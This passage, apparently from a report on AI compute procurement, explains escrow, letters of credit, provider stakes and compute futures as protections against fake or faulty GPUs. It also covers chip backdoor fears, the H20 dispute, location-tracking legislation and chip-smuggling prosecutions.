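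Most agreements compensate tenants with credits toward a later bill, and these credits can be much smaller than the loss. Suppose a tenant rents 1,024 GPUs at $3 an hour each, and a server with eight GPUs is down for ten hours. The credit for those eight GPUs is $240. If the failure also stopped the whole training job for an hour, the tenant paid $3,072 for computing time it couldn't use. A fairer credit would cover every GPU that the failure left idle. If failures continue, the tenant should also be able to end the contract and recover any advance payment.

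A refund may still leave the tenant worse off when prices are rising. Hindustan Times reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose by 60% in a year, so a refund at the old price would buy only about 63% as much time. It also reports that established providers now demand multi-year contracts with larger down payments, and that some desperate start-ups have turned to unreliable providers. Such customers have little bargaining power, and even less once they have paid, so they should try to make at least part of the payment depend on the acceptance test.

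## Escrow, letters of credit and other conditional payment

A buyer who has already paid can prove that a chip is fake and still lose the money. Escrow avoids this by having a third party hold the payment until the chip passes a test. It also reassures the seller, who might otherwise worry that the buyer will keep the chip and refuse to pay.

### An escrowed purchase, step by step

Suppose a company agrees to buy 64 accelerators from a broker for $30,000 each, or $1.92 million in total. The company and the broker appoint an escrow agent, usually a bank, a law firm or a licensed escrow company.

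1. **Deposit.** The buyer sends the $1.92 million to the agent, who tells the seller when the money has cleared. The seller then gives the buyer and the agent a list of serial numbers.
2. **Shipment.** The seller sends the goods in sealed crates to the agreed test site, with insurance for their full value.
3. **Witnessed test.** Both sides, or an inspector they have jointly appointed, watch someone open the crates, compare the serial numbers with the list, and run the test. Everyone present signs the results.
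4. **Release or return.** If the goods pass, the agent pays the seller. If they fail, the goods go back to the seller or into storage, and the agent refunds the buyer.
5. **Dispute.** If the two sides disagree about the result, the agent keeps the money until they settle or an arbiter decides.

The agent usually knows nothing about GPUs and won't want to judge whether one is slow or fake. The buyer and seller therefore need to settle four things in writing before the deposit:

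- The test: which programs and software versions to run, on how many units, on whose server, and what score counts as a pass.
- The deadlines, and what happens when one passes. For example, the agent might refund the buyer if the seller hasn't shipped within 14 days, and pay the seller if the buyer hasn't tested the goods within 10 days of delivery. Without such a rule, either side could freeze the money by doing nothing.
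- Custody: who holds the goods at each stage, who insures them, and who has a key to the room where they wait for the test.
- The arbiter: a named laboratory for technical questions, and a court or arbitration body for everything else.

Escrow costs little compared with the price of the goods. At 8% annual interest, tying up $30,000 for two weeks costs about $92, plus the agent's fee. A long dispute costs far more, because the accelerators lose value while they sit in storage.

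A dishonest seller may also set up a fake escrow company with a professional website, recommend it to the buyer, and disappear once the buyer has sent it the money. The website may copy the name and licence number of a real firm, so the buyer should look the firm up in the regulator's register and call the phone number listed there. California, for instance, licenses internet escrow companies. A buyer should be especially suspicious of a seller who will accept only one agent, or who sends new bank details shortly before the deposit is due.

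### When escrow makes honesty pay

Let P be the price, g the seller's cost for a genuine unit, and f the seller's cost for a fake. A fake passes the test with probability q. If it fails, the seller loses the sale and pays a penalty L, which might be a forfeited deposit or a court judgment.

An honest seller earns P − g. A cheat always spends f, receives P with probability q, and pays L with probability 1 − q, so on average he earns qP − f − (1 − q)L. Honesty pays at least as well as cheating when

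P − g ≥ qP − f − (1 − q)L,

which rearranges to

(1 − q)(P + L) ≥ g − f.

The left-hand side is the seller's expected loss from supplying a fake, and the right-hand side is the money he saves by doing so. With invented figures of P = $30,000, g = $25,000, f = $2,000 and no penalty, a fake saves $23,000. Honesty is then more profitable if q is below about 23%, so a test that catches four fakes in five is good enough.

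If the buyer pays in advance, the seller keeps P even when the buyer discovers the fake. Only the penalty can deter him, and the condition becomes

(1 − q)L ≥ g − f.

Without a penalty, cheating is profitable no matter how good the test is. The table gives the smallest penalty that would make honesty more profitable than cheating at the same illustrative prices.

| Chance that a fake passes | Penalty needed with escrow | Penalty needed with prepayment |
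|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | $24,211 |
| 20% | None | $28,750 |
| 50% | $16,000 | $46,000 |
| 90% | $200,000 | $230,000 |

Holding a chip's $30,000 price in escrow has the same effect as a $30,000 penalty, but nobody has to sue to collect it. This matters most with a grey-market broker, from whom a buyer may never collect a penalty.

The formula assumes that a fake is worthless to the seller once it has failed. If the agent returns it, the seller can try to sell it to another buyer, and the highest safe value of q falls from 23% to about 18%. This is another reason to have a laboratory keep disputed parts.

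Holding back a small part of the price isn't enough to deter cheating. If the buyer pays 80% on shipment and the rest after the test, a seller who cheats risks $6,000 to save $23,000, so cheating is profitable even if the test always catches it. The buyer in this example would have to hold back at least 77% of the price or rely on some other penalty.

A buyer of many chips can create a large penalty for cheating by reserving the right to reject the whole shipment if any chip is fake. A seller who slips one fake into a shipment of 100 risks losing his $5,000 profit on each of the other 99. Honesty would be more profitable even if the fake had a 95% chance of passing. The threat is weaker in a shortage, when he can quickly sell the rejected chips to someone else. Rejecting a whole shipment over a chip that is merely slow would also be unfair, since a few genuine chips in a large order will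 miss any speed threshold.

Escrow does little to deter sellers from passing off used chips as new, because inspection usually misses the wear. Suppose a used accelerator costs the seller $15,000, a new one costs $25,000, and a cleaned-up used one passes as new 90% of the time. The seller saves $10,000 by supplying the used one, and the expected loss from being caught is only $3,000. A one-year warranty would be a better deterrent, since a worn chip may fail within that time. The buyer could ask the escrow agent to hold back part of the price for the year, in case the seller refuses to honour the warranty.

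### Cheating by the buyer

Escrow also gives the buyer ways to cheat. If the market price falls from $30,000 to $26,000 before the test, a buyer who finds an excuse to reject the goods saves $4,000 a unit. The buyer may also threaten to reject them unless the seller lowers the price. A witnessed test with a numerical pass mark protects the seller best, because a buyer can easily find fault with goods that only have to be "satisfactory".

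In a worse fraud, the buyer accepts a genuine unit and returns a different one, keeping both the chip and the refund. One eBay customer, for example, returned an RTX 5090 without its die and memory. Serial numbers on labels offer little protection. If a data-centre GPU supports attestation, the seller can record the chip's unique number before shipment and check it again before the agent refunds the money. Consumer cards lack the attestation key, so the seller should insist that the witness stay with the card from when the crate is opened until it is resealed.

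The seller can also ask the buyer for a deposit on top of the price. The buyer forfeits this deposit if the arbiter finds that a rejected unit was good. Without the deposit, a buyer who rejects good chips risks only the cost of the test.

### Letters of credit

The letter of credit is an older form of conditional payment, used in international trade. The buyer's bank promises to pay the seller when the seller presents certain documents, such as an invoice, a transport document and an inspection certificate. The seller no longer has to trust the buyer to pay, and the buyer pays nothing until the seller has at least produced the documents.

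Most letters of credit incorporate UCP 600, the International Chamber of Commerce rules in force since 2007. Under these rules, a bank examines the documents, not the goods. It has up to five banking days to decide whether the documents appear to match the letter, and if they do, it must pay. It doesn't contact the inspector, and it takes no responsibility if a document turns out to be forged.

The buyer's wording therefore matters a great deal, and some phrases that seem to offer protection don't.

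| What the letter requires | How the bank applies it |
|---|---|
| "The accelerators must be genuine," with no document to prove it | Ignores the condition |
| An "inspection certificate" | Accepts one from anybody, including the seller, if it looks like an inspection certificate |
| A certificate from an "independent" inspector | Accepts one from anybody except the seller |
| A certificate from a named company, listing every serial number and stating that each unit passed a specified test | Rejects one with a different issuer or missing details, but can't tell whether the certificate is true |

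A seller with a false certificate can thus be paid for a container of scrap. Even a careful description of the test won't help if the inspector didn't perform it. In the nickel fraud, the sellers planned to obtain a false report from an inspection firm of their choice. The buyer should name an inspector it trusts and have the inspector send it a copy of the certificate directly, so that it can spot a forgery before the bank pays.

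Courts can stop a payment for fraud, but the buyer needs strong evidence and has to act quickly. In *Sztejn v. J. Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941), the leading American case, the buyer alleged that a seller had filled 50 crates with cow hair and rubbish instead of the bristles he had ordered. The New York court held that, if this was true, the bank could refuse to pay the seller. But the House of Lords decided in *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada* (1982) that a bank had to pay a seller who didn't know that someone else had put a false date on the shipping document. A buyer of fake chips may face the same problem if the broker believed a forged certificate was genuine.

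A letter of credit can instead require a certificate of a successful test at the buyer's site. This is safer for the buyer and makes the letter work much like escrow. But a buyer who has to sign the certificate can block payment by refusing, so sellers will want a neutral inspector to sign it. The bank can't judge an attestation report or a benchmark result, so the inspector should run both checks and certify the outcome in words the bank can compare with the letter.

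### Coinmint and Katena

Escrow and letters of credit are easiest to arrange for chips that already exist. A seller who has yet to make them usually needs money in advance, and the buyer has nothing to test. A dispute over Bitcoin-mining chips that a small company had designed but not yet made shows what can go wrong.

In spring 2021 Coinmint, which ran data centres for Bitcoin miners, wanted to buy its own mining machines. The leading maker had sold out, so Coinmint turned to a newcomer, Katena Computing. According to TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2024), the two first discussed a $100 million order, and Katena asked for half in advance because it had to pay TSMC to make the chips. They settled on a $150 million order with 25% down. Coinmint was to pay this $37.5 million within three days of signing in May 2021, but it missed the deadline and paid $23.4 million in stages between June and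 November. Katena then declared the contract void because the down payment was late and incomplete.

Coinmint sued in January 2023, while it was in arbitration with Katena. CoinDesk's *Coinmint Sues California Chipmaker for $23M, Alleging ‘Elaborate Deception’* (2023) reports its allegations against Katena and DX Corr, a chip design company. Coinmint said they had sold it machines that Katena could not deliver and did not intend to. Katena had allegedly won over Coinmint's chief financial officer with the prospect of a job and shares. When he asked Katena to recommend an expert to examine the technology, it allegedly suggested a man who was secretly working with a DX Corr executive who also owned part of Katena. Coinmint said it had paid $23.4 million "with no contractual protections" and received nothing. DX Corr asked the court to dismiss the case against it.

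In February 2024 the arbitrators rejected Coinmint's account and ruled for Katena. Coinmint had sought the return of its $23.4 million, while Katena had sought $37.5 million in liquidated damages, a sum fixed in advance for a breach of contract (American Arbitration Association, *Coinmint LLC v Katena Computing Technologies Inc*, 2024). According to CoinDesk (2024), the panel found that Katena had not misled Coinmint, that the chip had been close to tape-out, the point at which a designer sends the finished design to the factory, and that Katena had what it needed to start production. After subtracting the money already paid, the panel ordered Coinmint to pay about $14 million more. Coinmint argued that flaws in the proceedings had denied it due process, but a federal judge refused to set the award aside (TheEnergyMag, *Court Sides with Katena Confirming Arbitration over Coinmint*, 2024).

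Fraud was therefore not proven in this case, but the contract put Coinmint in a weak position whether or not it had been deceived. Coinmint owed the down payment within three days, before any chip existed to test. Coinmint says it received no machines, yet the ruling made it liable for about $37.5 million in total.

Ordinary escrow might not have solved the problem, because Katena couldn't have used money in escrow to pay TSMC. Coinmint and Katena could have agreed on staged payments instead, for example one when TSMC confirmed it had the design, another when sample chips passed a test, and the rest on delivery. Coinmint could also have asked for an advance payment guarantee, in which the seller's bank promises to refund the deposit if the seller fails to deliver. But a bank will charge a young company a lot for such a guarantee, if it offers one at all.

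Similar disputes over AI chips may be hard to find because many commercial contracts require arbitration, which is usually private. In 2023, Katena declined to discuss the case, citing confidentiality.

### Paying for rented capacity

In the simplest form of conditional payment for cloud compute, the buyer pays for each hour after using it and stops renting if a machine fails a test. A small prepaid balance also puts little money at risk.

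Reserved clusters are riskier. A tenant who reserves 1,024 GPUs for three years at $3 an hour each agrees to pay about $80.7 million. If the provider asks for 25% in advance, the tenant pays $20.2 million, possibly before the cluster exists. If the provider then goes bankrupt, the tenant will usually have to claim a refund as an unsecured creditor, ranking behind any lenders that took the GPUs as security.

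The tenant's risk also depends on when the provider applies the deposit to rent. In this example, the deposit covers nine months. If the provider applies it to the first nine months, the tenant's money is at risk for less than a year after the cluster opens, but if the provider applies it to the last nine, the full $20.2 million stays at risk for 27 months. Tenants should ask for the first arrangement, though a provider will prefer the second because the deposit also protects it against a tenant who stops paying.

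An escrow agent can hold the deposit until the cluster passes its acceptance test, or the provider's bank can guarantee a refund. Either arrangement protects the customer if the cluster opens late or never opens. A provider that needs the deposit to buy the GPUs will resist escrow, as Katena might have for the same reason. That need is also a warning that the provider may not be able to repay the deposit.

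### Provider stakes

Open rental networks can't easily sue an anonymous owner, so some require the owner to lock up a deposit, or stake, and confiscate it if the owner cheats. The inequality for escrow also applies here, where P is the price of a task, g is the cost of running it properly, f is the cost of faking it, and L is the stake. If the network pays only for work that passes its check, an owner caught cheating loses both P and L.

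Crynux's *A Practical Verification Mechanism for Decentralized GPU Sharing* describes a network that gives each task to three randomly chosen machines and compares the answers. If one answer differs from the other two, the network confiscates the stake of the machine that gave it. An attacker can get a false answer accepted if he owns at least two of the three machines and has them both return it.

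Crynux calls the probability of this p and sets the stake at pP / (1 − p), the point at which cheating brings in nothing on average. For a $0.10 task in a network of 1,000 machines, the results are:

| Share of honest machines | Chance that cheating succeeds | Stake |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97.2% | $3.50 |
| 1% | 99.97% | $372 |

With this stake, the left-hand side of the inequality, (1 − q)(P + L), equals P. Honesty therefore pays whenever faking a task saves no more than the task's price, which is true for any owner who can run the task at a profit. Crynux's stake is slightly higher than necessary. If running the task costs $0.08 and faking it costs nothing, $2.78 would be enough when 10% of the machines are honest. Crynux suggests doubling its own figure in practice.

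Crynux calculated these small stakes only from the attacker's point of view. If one attacker owns 90% of the machines, an honest machine will have two dishonest partners about 81% of the time. They outvote it, and the network confiscates its stake. Honest owners would soon leave rather than risk $3.50 on those terms to earn $0.10. The method can work only if most machines are honest or the cheats don't cooperate.

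Crynux acknowledges other weaknesses. An attacker could avoid ever losing a stake by returning a false answer when two of his machines received the same task and abandoning the task otherwise. He could also wait for someone else's answer and copy it. Networks can prevent copying by having each machine submit a hash of its answer before anyone reveals theirs. Abandoned tasks are harder to deal with because a penalty would also hit honest owners whose connections failed.

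The comparison also requires honest machines to give identical answers, so Crynux accepts only tasks for which they should. If it accepted an unsuitable task, an honest owner could lose a stake because different GPUs round differently. Running every task three times also takes a lot of compute, although Crynux expects to reduce this to two runs in most cases. And since the stakes are in cryptocurrency tokens, a scandal that lowered the token's price would weaken the deterrent just when it was needed.

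### Compute futures

A futures contract fixes a price today for something at a later date. Some contracts end with delivery, so someone has to check the goods. Others settle in cash, with the losing side paying the winning side the difference between the agreed price and a published index. These contracts require no inspection because no goods are delivered.

In August 2026 CME Group (2026), which runs several of the largest futures exchanges, announced contracts on the rental prices of the H100 and B200. Silicon Data, the company behind the SiliconMark benchmark, would publish the price indexes. CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) sets the size of each contract at 730 GPU-hours, or one GPU for a month. A company that expects to rent an H100 next year could buy a contract at $3 an hour. If the index then stood at $3.50, the company would receive 730 ×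 $0.50 = $365 to offset the higher rent.

The company still has to rent a real GPU and check it by the usual methods. The contract protects it against rising prices but not against a bad provider. It would receive the same $365 even if its own "H100" turned out to be an A100.

The protection also depends on how the index defines a GPU-hour. An hour on a single H100 PCIe card costs less than an hour on an SXM module in a large, well-connected cluster, and prices vary with region and contract length. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* reports that Silicon Data's indexes track on-demand prices. If on-demand prices rise by 20% while three-year reservations rise by 60%, a company that reserves clusters will recover only part of its extra cost. Genuine H100s also differ in speed, which makes a GPU-hour harder to define. CME's rival Intercontinental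 Exchange (ICE) plans a cash-settled contract on a different index, NATIVX COIL, so the two exchanges could publish different prices for similar hardware.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) raised many of these problems in August in its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026). Its preliminary view is that companies set most prices in private deals, that a few dominant companies might be able to manipulate the market, and that compute may not yet be standardised or traded enough to support futures. It expects most contracts to settle in cash because delivering compute would be difficult. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the CFTC also asked whether to allow contracts to settle at a price it can't verify for itself.

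*华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 金融界, describes some of the replies. Andrawes Bahou, who runs the start-up Compute Desk, warned that an index of on-demand and short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation, because there are so few trades that moving the price is cheap. Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, said that related companies could trade with each other to fake demand. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that without American futures, trading might move to scattered platforms or offshore.

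An example with invented numbers illustrates Bahou's worry. A trader with 10,000 contracts gains $730,000 if the index rises by 10 cents. If he could cause that rise by renting 500 GPUs for a month at $1 an hour above the market price, the extra rent would cost him $365,000, half his gain. He might spend even less by listing GPUs that don't exist, as people did on io.net. Cash settlement therefore moves part of the verification from the buyer to the index publisher, who has to make sure that the prices come from real rentals of real H100s.

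WatersTechnology's *New GPU indexes to provide transparency into AI compute* names the trading firms DRW and Jump Trading as backers of Silicon Data, the index's publisher. Both firms intend to trade the new contracts based on its prices, according to 金融界. Anyone trading against them would want to know exactly how Silicon Data collects its prices and who can see them early, though these ties don't mean that the firms would influence the index.

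CME's contracts had not started trading as of November 2026. *AI算力期货10月上市计划生变* (金融界, 2026) reports that CME had planned to launch them on 5 October, but that on 21 September the CFTC extended its review by 45 days because of "novel or complex" issues. *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (Srinivasan, 2026) reports more than 100 responses to the request for comment by late October. On 4 November CME agreed to wait another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract during that time. Trading is therefore unlikely before early 2027.

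It is less clear whether a similar product was already on sale elsewhere. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive complained in August that the prediction market Kalshi already offered one. In November, 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨* listed Kalshi only among the companies that had announced plans.

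## Purchases between rival states and outside legal channels

A government that buys chips from a rival country also has to worry that they may contain undisclosed functions, such as a way to report their location or shut them down from abroad. A chip can have such a function even if it is new, matches the model on the invoice and runs at the expected speed. Attestation can't rule this out, because it only confirms that the chip is what the manufacturer made.

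### Proving that a function is absent

Suppose someone alleges that an accelerator stops working when it receives a certain 128-bit number. If the accuser knows the number, they can prove the claim in a second by sending it. An inspector who doesn't know it has to search about 3.4 × 10^38 possibilities, which would take a million chips, each trying a billion numbers a second, about 10^16 years. A year of testing without a shutdown would therefore be almost no evidence against the claim.

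This is an easy case, because the inspector knows what kind of trigger to look for. A designer could also use a date or a pattern in the training data as the trigger. The function might leak a password instead of stopping the chip, using tiny changes in timing that would look like ordinary variation.

Reading the design is more promising, since a circuit that checks for a secret number has to appear somewhere in it. But the inspector must then confirm that the chip matches the design, and nobody can yet do this reliably for a chip as complex as an accelerator. The inspector must also tell a deliberate backdoor from a mistake, when either may let an outsider take control and a careful designer would make a backdoor look like a mistake.

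Firmware makes the question harder, because an accelerator accepts any firmware its maker has signed, and a later update could add a function that is absent today. The owner can refuse the update, but the faults it would have fixed then remain.

A maker with nothing to hide therefore can't prove it, and a government can remain suspicious for as long as it likes.

### The H20 dispute

The H20 is a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to meet US export limits on China. In July 2025, soon after the Trump administration lifted an effective ban on selling it there, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), demanded that Nvidia explain the chip's "vulnerabilities and backdoors". The CAC's statement of 31 July, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), gives two grounds: US lawmakers had called for exported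 chips to include tracking, and American AI experts had said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature.

The lawmakers' proposal had not become law, and the experts were describing what Nvidia could build. Neither was a finding about the H20, and the statement included no test results and no example of a chip that had reported its position or shut down.

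Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody remote access or control. It expanded on this in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at Washington as much as Beijing. The post cites the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with built-in access for the US government, which introduced it in 1993. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip. Nvidia argues that hackers would find and exploit any kill switch, which is a good reason not to build one but doesn't prove that Nvidia hasn't.

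Chinese state media pressed the accusation in August. People's Daily demanded "convincing security proofs", and Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that Nvidia's chips could allow "remote shutdown" through a hardware backdoor, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. Paul Triolo, an American analyst of Chinese technology, was "skeptical" of a deliberate backdoor, according to a reader's comment under Schneier's *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*. The reader also pointed out that metal racks and buildings block satellite positioning signals, and that a shutdown command would have to arrive by radio or cable, and an owner can guard both.

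The regulator didn't need proof to affect sales. The laws it cited cap fines for a company at 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), but Geopolitechs considered a formal cybersecurity review a more serious threat. The American memory maker Micron failed such a review in May 2023, less than two months after the review began, and some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products. Nvidia did not face a formal review at that stage. However, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that by 12 August, Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and national security work.

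In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much more powerful chip. US officials approved the sale of about 880,000 chips, including H200s and AMD's MI325X, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026). But Beijing was slow to let its companies buy them. The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026) adds that the H200s, which Nvidia's suppliers assemble in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. No evidence suggests that anyone tampered with them there, but a buyer who already feared American backdoors is unlikely to have welcomed the detour. In November 2026 Nvidia said it had stopped selling H200s under these licences.

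China's conduct is consistent with both a real fear of backdoors and a wish to help Chinese chip makers. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier, according to the Townhall opinion piece *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). A regulator with either motive would have discouraged purchases of the H20, so its notices are weak evidence of whether it had found a backdoor.

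### Location verification

Washington wants exported chips to report their location, one of the functions Beijing says it fears. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Department of Commerce to require a way to check whether exported advanced chips have gone to a forbidden country. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors announced the charges over Super Micro's servers. The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records the vote as 42 to 0.

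The committee's version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical measures, including "periodic on-site audits" at the approved destination, so it would not necessarily require a tracker in every chip. The Commerce Department would choose among these measures and have up to a year to act. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice. The alleged preparations in the Super Micro case support this objection.

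The most demanding option is a "ping", in which a GPU answers a message and the delay in its reply gives the maximum distance it could be from the sender. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible* (2026) notes that Foster has nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not comment. His account is plausible because Nvidia has since begun requiring some customers to use software that does part of what the bill would require.

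Supporters argue that location checks would let the United States export more chips. Without them, according to the Center for AI Safety, officials must either restrict sales broadly, which drives customers to Chinese suppliers, or approve sales and accept large-scale smuggling. The group says that pings protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. A ping doesn't need to read the customer's data, but the location of a military data centre may itself be secret, and a government may not want an American company to know where its chips are.

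Opponents expect such fears to reduce American companies' sales. One, writing in Townhall, had voted as a congressman for a 1998 law that put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by advertising satellites without American parts. The comparison with AI chips is useful, but imperfect because a satellite maker could find other suppliers more easily than a data centre can replace Nvidia's chips and software.

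Foreign buyers may also fear that tracking will lead to restrictions on the chips they have bought. A location report can't switch off a chip, but the maker could use it to decide which buyers to deny updates. A press report quoted in Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* described the original bill as leaving open the possibility of remote kill switches. Buyers have to consider future American laws as well as the present one, and they can't predict those laws by inspecting the chips.

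By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If it becomes law that month with the one-year limit intact, Commerce could wait until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

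### Nvidia's tracking software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced an optional monitoring service, later named Fleet Intelligence. A small program on each server collects data about the GPUs, such as their power use, temperature and errors, and sends it to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia planned to publish the program's source code so that customers could check what it sends. The program can't change a GPU's settings or, according to TechSpot, disable a GPU.

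On 30 November 2026, under pressure from Congress, which was about to question its executives about chip smuggling, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence tool mandatory for neoclouds outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool uses server data and communication delays to assess location and covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Even if each of these equalled three H100s, together they would provide less than 2% of the computing power that the industry had sold by the end of 2025. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), Nvidia did not say when the requirement would take effect or exactly how it would verify location in an audit.

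The requirement also weakens the distinction Nvidia drew in 2025 between dangerous hardware controls and software that runs "with the user's knowledge and consent". A neocloud that must accept the software to remain a customer still knows about it, but its consent is less voluntary.

Location verification also has limited accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but perhaps not the Malaysian state of Johor from Singapore, which lies across a narrow strait.

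A correct location doesn't identify the user, which is a more serious limit. Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity in Johor, according to an S&P Global report that The Korea Times cites. A GPU there may never have left its approved building, even if only a company in Beijing uses it. The US government therefore issued a separate rule in November 2026 that requires overseas data centres serving customers in certain countries to identify the end users. Checking those names means examining company records rather than chips, and even that may be difficult. The Business Times describes how New York Times reporters looked for New Matrix, a Chinese company that US officials had cleared to assemble H200s into servers, and found an empty shell at its listed address.

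### What a suspicious government could do

A government could ask to read the chip's design files and the source code of its firmware. Britain tried something similar with Huawei's telecoms equipment. From 2010, a Huawei-funded centre in Banbury examined the company's code for the British authorities. In 2019 the centre's oversight board said it could give only limited assurance about the equipment. Inspectors had found serious faults, which British officials blamed on poor engineering rather than the Chinese state. They had also struggled to confirm that the code they read was the code in the equipment. Nvidia would have another reason to refuse such a request from China, because its designs would be extremely valuable to Huawei.

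Joint inspection would reduce the need to trust the seller's choice of samples. After delivery, the two governments could pick some chips at random for experts from both sides to take apart, while most go into service. But this adds little if every chip contains the same hidden function and the experts can't recognise it.

If two states agreed to limit AI development and relied on chips to report how their owners used them, the state under inspection would fear that the reporting circuit could be used to spy on it, and the other would fear that the owner had altered the circuit. Arms-control researchers have considered a similar problem with instruments for measuring nuclear warheads. One answer is for the two sides to build several identical instruments together, then choose at random which to use and which to dismantle. This is much easier with a simple detector than with an AI chip, so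 both sides might find it easier to trust a separate, simpler device that monitors the chips from outside.

A buyer who can't inspect a chip can try to contain it. China's Ministry of State Security recommended watching for abnormal network traffic, checking device logs, and using domestic chips in sensitive posts. Running the chip in a data centre with no outside connection offers stronger protection, because a shutdown command can't reach it by cable and stolen data can't leave that way. Isolation wouldn't stop a chip with a built-in expiry date, or one whose trigger was hidden in data that the owner loaded. It also wouldn't suit a cloud provider, whose customers have to connect from outside.

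Control of the firmware would help too. If Nvidia gave a buyer the source code, the buyer could compile it and check that the result matched the version on the chip, or even sign its own version. But a buyer who could replace the firmware might also remove location reporting or any limit on the chip's speed, so the United States is unlikely to allow this for the countries that want it most.

A country that makes its own chips no longer depends on a foreign designer, but it may still depend on foreign equipment. Chinese factories, for example, still use machines from companies such as the Dutch firm ASML. Under the Match Act, another bill in the US defence package, ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. Lithography machines are unlikely to be used for spying, but they eventually stop working without maintenance. A domestic designer could also add a hidden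 function, although its own government would have more power to punish it.

Governments can apply stricter rules to some computers than to others. A shutdown that would be expensive for a video recommendation company might be disastrous for an army. China's H20 notices were strictest for government and security work, which is a reasonable way to manage a risk that nobody can measure.

### Buyers outside legal channels

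A Chinese company that buys smuggled chips usually just wants to know whether it will get working chips for its money. It can still measure their memory and speed, but it can't easily ask the manufacturer about a serial number, make a warranty claim or sue the seller. It therefore depends heavily on the people who arrange the deal.

One example is Operation Gatekeeper, an investigation that the US Justice Department announced in December 2025. Prosecutors say the smuggling ring exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty, bought from Lenovo by giving false assurances about the end users. The Wire China describes his second order, for 300 baseboards with 2,400 GPUs, priced at $55.6 million. In January 2025 Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company, wired $1.5 million to Hsu's company, which paid Lenovo the same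 sum as a deposit two days later. Federal agents seized the first shipment in February. Fortune Global would have had difficulty asking Lenovo for a refund, because Hsu had told Lenovo that the customer was an AI company in Thailand.

In May 2025 agents quietly removed other GPUs from a warehouse in New Jersey, and the smugglers seem to have thought thieves had taken them. According to prosecutors, someone connected with Fortune Global offered an undercover agent a $1 million ransom but insisted on inspecting the chips first. Benlin Yuan, who ran the American subsidiary of a Beijing data-centre company, allegedly sent a team. They opened the boxes, which bore the false "SANDKYAN" labels, and compared the contents with photographs of the original Nvidia labels. They were satisfied, and an associate paid. When the smugglers came back the next day with three lorries, agents detained the goods.

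The goods were real, so the inspection seems to have worked, but the smugglers were mistaken about the seller. A bank or a court would normally help a buyer establish who the seller is and whether he owns the goods, but these buyers could use neither and relied on personal connections instead. In a group chat, an employee of Yuan's parent company called Fortune Global its "best friend" and promised "an all-out effort". Yuan and a third defendant, Fanyue Gong, had pleaded not guilty by early 2026.

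In the second case, from November 2025, the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) names four defendants. They are accused of using false paperwork, fake contracts and Janford Realtor, a Florida company that had never handled any real estate, to export 400 A100s in two shipments. Agents stopped two more shipments, which contained ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s. A buyer who looked up Janford in a company register would have found a real company, but one in an unlikely line of business for a chip seller.

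These cases provide little evidence on black-market prices. Lenovo's price in Hsu's second order works out at about $23,200 a GPU, but this is what the smugglers agreed to pay, not what they charged. Gerut describes an alleged plan to buy 750 servers for $170 million, or about $227,000 each, and a message with a promise of millions in profit per order. The Florida defendants allegedly received $3.89 million from China. If all of it was for the 400 A100s, the price was about $9,700 each, but some of it may have been for the consignments that agents stopped.

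There is equally little evidence of cheating. Neither case includes an allegation that a buyer received fake or lower-grade chips, though a cheated buyer would have had to admit to smuggling to complain. The recorded losses came from seizures.

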